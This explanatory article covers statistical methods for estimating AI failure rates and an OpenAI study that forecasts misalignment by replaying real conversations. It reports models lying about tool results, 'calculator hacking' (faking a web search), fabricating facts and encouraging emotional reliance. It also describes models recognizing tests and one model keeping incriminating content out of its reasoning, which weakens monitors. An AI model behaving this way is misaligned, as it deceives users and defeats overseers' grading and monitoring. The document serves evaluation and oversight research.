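Pooling assumes that a small stratum probably resembles the others, but the stratum an evaluator most needs to find does not. Suppose there are 100 strata with 50 tests each, and the true failure rate is 0.2% in 99 of them and 4% in the other. The dangerous stratum has two failures on average. If pooling adds the equivalent of 500 tests with one failure, the estimate for that stratum is 3/550, or 0.55%, about a seventh of the true rate. The evaluator would need about 450 tests there for the pooled estimate to reach 2%.

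Herlihy and colleagues saw the same effect in data on five commercial speech-recognition systems. The systems made the most errors for Black men and the fewest for white women, and the regression pulled the estimates for both groups towards the average. It pulled them further when the researchers averaged each person's results, which reduced the data from 4,282 recordings to 105 speakers.

Raw rates cause false alarms instead. About nine of the 99 ordinary strata would have at least one failure by chance, which would give them raw rates of 2% or more. Raw rates would also miss the dangerous stratum 13% of the time, when it had no failures and so a raw rate of zero.

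How much the error matters depends on what the estimate is for. If the dangerous stratum has 1% of the traffic, the true overall rate is 238 failures per 100,000, and the average pooled estimate is about 203. That may be close enough for planning, but a sevenfold error in the stratum itself is too large for deciding whether to release the product there. When every stratum has the same number of tests, pooling doesn't change their order, so the dangerous one would probably still rank near the top, but its estimate of 0.55% might look acceptable.

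Stratum-level predictors can reduce the problem by changing the average towards which the model pulls a stratum's estimate. If the failure rate in other strata involving crises is 2%, and the model gives that rate the weight of 100 tests, two failures in 50 tests give an estimate of 4/150, or 2.7%. Medicare's model hid the higher mortality at low-volume hospitals until researchers added hospital volume as a predictor. This approach works only if the evaluator knows in advance what the dangerous strata have in common.

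A heavier-tailed prior allows for a few strata that are very different from the rest. In the logistic model, the evaluator can replace the normal distributions with *t* distributions, which make extreme effects more likely. In the simple case, she could assume that 99% of strata follow the original prior and 1% belong to a dangerous group with an average failure rate of 5%. She would give her prior for that group the same weight as 20 tests.

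| Failures in 50 tests | Raw rate | Original prior | Heavier-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.18% | 0.19% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.36% | 0.42% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.55% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.73% | 3.8% |

The heavier-tailed prior barely changes the estimate after one failure, but after three it makes the estimate five times as high as under the original prior. However, the 1% and the 5% are guesses, and an evaluator will rarely have seen enough dangerous strata to check them. She can show how much such guesses matter by reporting results for several priors, as HIP-LLM does. For example, with one failure in 50 tests, the estimate is 0.36% if the original prior has the weight of 500 tests and 1.1% if it has the weight of 50.

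Posterior predictive checks compare the real results with data simulated from the fitted model. Under the original prior, only about 7% of simulated tables with 100 strata would contain a stratum with three or more failures. If the real table contains one, the evaluator has reason to doubt the model. She should check the worst stratum, because one bad stratum in 100 has little effect on the average fit. These checks cannot find a dangerous stratum if all its tests happened to pass.

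Pooling only among similar cases may also help. *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (2025) does this with side effects in clinical trials and claims to stabilize the estimates "without masking real signals". It argues that rates that remain high after pooling are supported by more coherent evidence. This is a reason to trust those rates, but pooling could still have lowered another rate that really was high.

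Evaluators should publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates so that readers can see when the two conflict. For example, a stratum with two failures in 50 tests has an unpooled 95% interval of 0.5% to 13.7%, which barely includes a pooled estimate of 0.55%. The evaluator should then run more tests in that stratum. If another 500 tests produced 20 failures, the raw rate would still be 4%, but the pooled estimate would rise to 2.2%.

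## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

A developer that keeps records of past conversations can forecast a new model's failure rate without weighting any test prompts. It draws a random sample of conversations with the old model, has the new model write the next reply in each, and counts the failures. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. In their study of OpenAI's models, the forecasts usually got the direction of change right when a type of failure became much more or less common. Overall, though, they were no more accurate than assuming that the rates would stay the same.

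### From past conversations to a forecast

Let Y be the model already in use and X the one the developer plans to release. The procedure has five steps.

1. Sample users' messages uniformly from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
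4. Label every reply with an automatic grader whose instructions stay fixed from then on.
5. After release, apply the same grader to X's real replies.

For one category of failure, *r*(X→Y) is the share of X's replies that fail when X answers messages from conversations with Y. The realized rate, *r*(X), is the share that fail after release. The forecast is simply

*r*(X) ≈ *r*(X→Y).

In a uniform sample, each kind of conversation is about as common as it was in past traffic, so every importance weight is 1. The evaluator still has to assume that people will use X as they used Y, and that X behaves in the replay as it will in the product.

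The replay covers only one reply per conversation, because the user's later messages responded to what Y had written. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their estimates.

### Four releases and 20 kinds of failure

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. It left out Codex and OpenAI's employees, as well as the business customers, temporary chats and other traffic mentioned earlier.

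Graders based on GPT-5 looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

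After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. One made the forecasts from difficult prompts look worse than they were. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made a forecast of "no change" look poor. Correcting both mistakes weakened the case for the replay.

| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Better than assuming no change | p | Better than difficult prompts | p |
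|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 6 March | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Updated, 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from one-sided tests of the average score across categories. Only the first version predates the release, and it did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say that the final p-value of 0.047 shouldn't count as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered and doesn't mention the update.

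### Predicting the direction of change

The difficult prompts, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, cover nine of the content categories, so three releases give 27 changes to predict. The realized rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7.

The replay was right in every case where the difficult prompts were right, and in five others. Three of those five concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts, so those prompts could not predict any change. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The changes in extremism are also uncertain. GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 per 100,000 represents one or two unsafe replies in about 200,000 conversations.

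Among the 14 smaller changes, the replay got 8 right and the difficult prompts got 9, which was little better than guessing. A developer can't tell before release which changes will be large, so it can't use the 12 out of 13 result to judge how far to trust any particular forecast.

### Predicting the rate itself

Across all three releases, the logarithms of the forecast and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91, and OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold. (A forecast of 15 or 6.7 is 1.5-fold off if the realized rate is 10.) But failure rates differ so much between categories that last year's rates would also correlate strongly with this year's. For GPT-5.4, the realized rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the published forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

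The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, realized | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
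| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something.

The registered test scored each forecast by how surprising the outcome would have been if the forecast were true. With a forecast *p* and a realized rate *r*, the score per reply is

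−[*r* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *r*) × ln(1 − *p*)],

and lower is better. Common failures affect this score most, so three categories largely decided the result. What the replay gained on lying about tools, it lost on fabricated facts, and it lost more than half as much again on calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better on large changes, which are the ones that matter. It beat "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. However, this division favours the replay because it groups together the cases where "no change" was badly wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the replay succeeded with large changes, but not that it failed to beat "no change" overall.

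To forecast production rates from the difficult prompts, the researchers fitted a straight line for each category to the logarithms of the test and production rates of the three earlier models. This method failed badly for non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to those difficult prompts, so the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, while the actual rate was 11.4. Replaying real conversations gave a forecast of 12.0.

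### Changed conversations and an unfaithful replay

A forecast can be wrong because people had different conversations with the new model, or because the replay did not reproduce the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release:

forecast / realized rate = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The first factor compares the same model on old and new conversations, so it measures the change in conversations. The second compares replayed GPT-5.4 with the real product on the same traffic. If the replay were perfect, the second factor would be 1, apart from random variation.

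The largest errors came mainly from the second factor, imperfect replay. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so imperfect replay must have contributed a factor of at least about eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they say they have since fixed.

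Stratification, importance weighting and raking can correct only the first factor. If an evaluator had perfect weights but ran her tests in the same environment, her estimate of the rate of calculator hacking would still have been off by a factor of eight. The mix matters too, because the difficult prompts gave failure rates far above those in traffic, whereas the replay starts with nearly the right conversations.

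A developer can estimate the second factor before release by having the old model replay its own conversations. GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 37.6 of every 100,000 replayed replies, compared with 56.0 of every 100,000 real ones, so the replay missed a third of the harassment. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5. Multiplying that by 56.0/37.6 gives 54, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. But the same correction makes some forecasts worse, and across the nine categories with published figures it reduces the typical error only from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold.

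This also helps explain why the direction forecasts worked better than the rate forecasts. The direction forecasts compared two replays, *r*(X→Y) and *r*(Y→Y), so any error that affected both models equally cancelled out.

Using more recent conversations might reduce the first factor. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 measurements began. For the typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks.

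### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't access ChatGPT's records, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. Williams and colleagues had three models answer 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these replays were off by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

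*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. Errors were reportedly about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to AI agents as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold that the same post gives for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A few extreme errors probably dominate the 37-fold figure.

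Neither study tried reweighting WildChat. An outsider could reweight its conversations to match ChatGPT's published topic shares, but the gain would be limited because even forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75. If reweighting made WildChat equally accurate, its average error would shrink by a factor of about 1.4.

Some differences would be easy to correct by reweighting. About two thirds of WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages. If only half of ChatGPT's were that short, reweighting 100,000 WildChat conversations by length would still leave an effective sample size of about 89,000. But WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains few conversations in which the model uses tools or works on long tasks. Reweighting can't add kinds of use that are missing or change the earlier replies in each conversation, which came from GPT-3.5 and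 GPT-4.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the graders, the average WildChat error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the increase was not statistically significant. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

A public collection of conversations, such as WildChat, allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 as a judge to flag misaligned responses. Anthropic's automated auditing tool, Petri, had also scored 11 of the models, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking,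 but o3 is also an OpenAI model and might have the same bias.

### Whether the model recognizes a test

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues measured models' recognition of being tested in three ways, using conversations and tasks completed by GPT-5.2.

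| GPT-5.2 | Replay | Production | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model, when asked, calls it a test | 5.1% | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.8–76% |
| The model's reasoning reveals that it suspects an alignment test | 0.007% | 0.018% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |

The conventional tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations mistaken for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. One commenter on Williams and colleagues' forum post suggests that tool errors also trigger suspicion, and that this is why the rate is slightly lower in replay.

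The model may still be able to tell replays from real conversations, even though the percentages are similar. The second copy judged each conversation separately, and it might do better if it saw a real reply and a replayed one side by side. The comparison also leaves out the difficult prompts. Because those prompts come from real users, an unfamiliar style can't explain why they forecast changes less well than the replay did.

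### Agents that use tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and send requests over the network. Repeating those actions on live systems with an untested model could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. The simulator has a record of the original task and a copy of the code from that time. It can also look up past tool responses and read from network services without changing anything.

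Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. When the simulator had all this help, GPT-5.4 chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without the help. GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, so it may have overlooked mistakes that another model would notice. Its failure rates in simulation were similar to those in its real work. For the next model, GPT-5.5, the study forecasts failure rates but doesn't report the actual ones.

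OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its safety report for that model, used replays of both chat and coding. It describes the chat method as "still experimental", with estimates that are sometimes significantly biased. In the coding replay, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, almost always in minor ways. Both models showed the second most serious grade of misbehaviour at a rate of 0.01%, and neither showed the most serious grade.

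### New uses and rare failures

Replaying old conversations can't show what people will ask once a model can do something new. The four releases in the study were similar models launched within about seven months. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

The new model may also change conversations that would have happened anyway. Suppose it flatters users more, and some of them come to depend on it over several weeks. The replay uses histories that the old model helped to write, so it measures harm in the new model's next reply but not the additional risky conversations. A table that adjusts for the share of crises omits them too. The forecast for emotional reliance was three times too low. Omitting these conversations would produce such an error, but an unfaithful replay must also account for part of it.

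Measuring rare failures takes very large samples. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as in the methods for estimating rare outputs. OpenAI also describes a tool called LASER that uses classifiers to find the most informative conversations for evaluation.

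The search for new kinds of failure has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues say the search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. It found nothing new in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, so they conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. This assumes that the search never misses a problem that appears at least ten times, and their only supporting example is calculator hacking, a fairly common failure.

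### Graders and outside checks

The same grader labels the replayed and the real replies, so the forecast can match the realized rate even if the grader misses many failures in both. Grading errors that affect only one model are worse for the forecast. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations led the grader to flag facts as fabricated when they weren't, perhaps more often for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4.

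Many of the misalignment graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to infer its intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to worse detection, though Astra also did better on other alignment tests.

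OpenAI employees wrote the study, and the company also defined the failures, ran the graders and holds the conversations. No outside group seems to have replicated the results on private traffic from OpenAI or any other developer. Because the forecasts and realized rates are public, outsiders can repeat the comparison with "no change", but they can't check whether the graders labelled the conversations correctly.
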